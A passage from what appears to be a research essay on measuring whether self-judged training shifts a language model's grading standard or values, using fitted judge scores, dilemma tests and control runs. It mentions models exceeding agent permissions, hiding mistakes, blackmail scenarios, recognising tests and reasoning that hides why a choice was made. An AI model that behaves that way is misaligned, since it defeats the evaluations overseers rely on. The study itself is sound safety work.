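
The fixed set should include answers from every round and from other models, with their quality *q* rated by people or checked against known answers. For a feature *f*, such as length or agreement with the user, researchers can then fit the scores of the judge from round *t*:

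$$s_t(y) = a_t + k_t\,q(y) + b_t\,f(y)$$

The number *a*_t measures how generous the judge is, *k*_t how strongly it responds to quality, and *b*_t how strongly it responds to the feature. The most useful number is the ratio *b*_t/*k*_t, which is how much extra quality has the same effect on the judge as one more unit of the feature.

Suppose that in round one, the judge's score rises by *k* = 1 point for each point of quality and by *b* = 0.02 points for every 100 characters. By round five, the judge gives nearly everything high marks, with *k* down to 0.25 and *b* down to 0.01. The length bias has halved in points, but 100 extra characters now offset 0.04 points of quality instead of 0.02. Length therefore counts twice as much relative to quality, which would be missed by comparing only raw scores.

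Researchers should repeat the scoring with several rewordings of the grading prompt. If the ratio has changed only under the original wording, training has altered how the model follows one set of instructions. If it has changed under several wordings, it is more likely that the model's standard has changed.

The dilemmas should test choices, such as whether to report a mistake or exceed an agent's permissions, and not only refusals, because refusal rates can fall after almost any fine-tuning. Researchers would need about 435 independent scenarios per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 5% to 10% at the usual significance level, and about 1,060 to detect a rise from 5% to 8%.

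The two results can then be read together:

| Judge's trade-off on the fixed answers | Conduct in unrelated dilemmas | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Style, or a habit that pleases the judge |
| Changed | Unchanged | A changed standard for this kind of grading |
| Unchanged | Changed | A side effect of training |
| Changed | Changed | Possible value drift |

Two comparison runs would help identify the cause, one with a frozen copy of the first judge and one with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. If the model's behavior changes equally in all three runs, self-judging is not responsible. If it changes only when the judge trains along with the policy, that supports the argument from the model's own standard.

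Finally, researchers could try to undo the change by training the final policy on the original prompts, with labels from the first judge, until its answers to them return to normal. If its behavior in the unrelated dilemmas also returns to normal, the change was probably tied to the training task. If it still misbehaves in those dilemmas, value drift is the better explanation.

*Meta-Rewarding* already includes a simple version of the first measurement, and Zhang and colleagues made the second after one self-judged round. Doing both over several rounds could still give a false result. Models may recognise a test, particularly a famous one. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this by using models that had finished their initial training before the blackmail scenarios became public. Misconduct may also appear only in contexts that resemble the training prompts, so some of the dilemmas should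 resemble them. And a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it made a choice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and recommends methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.
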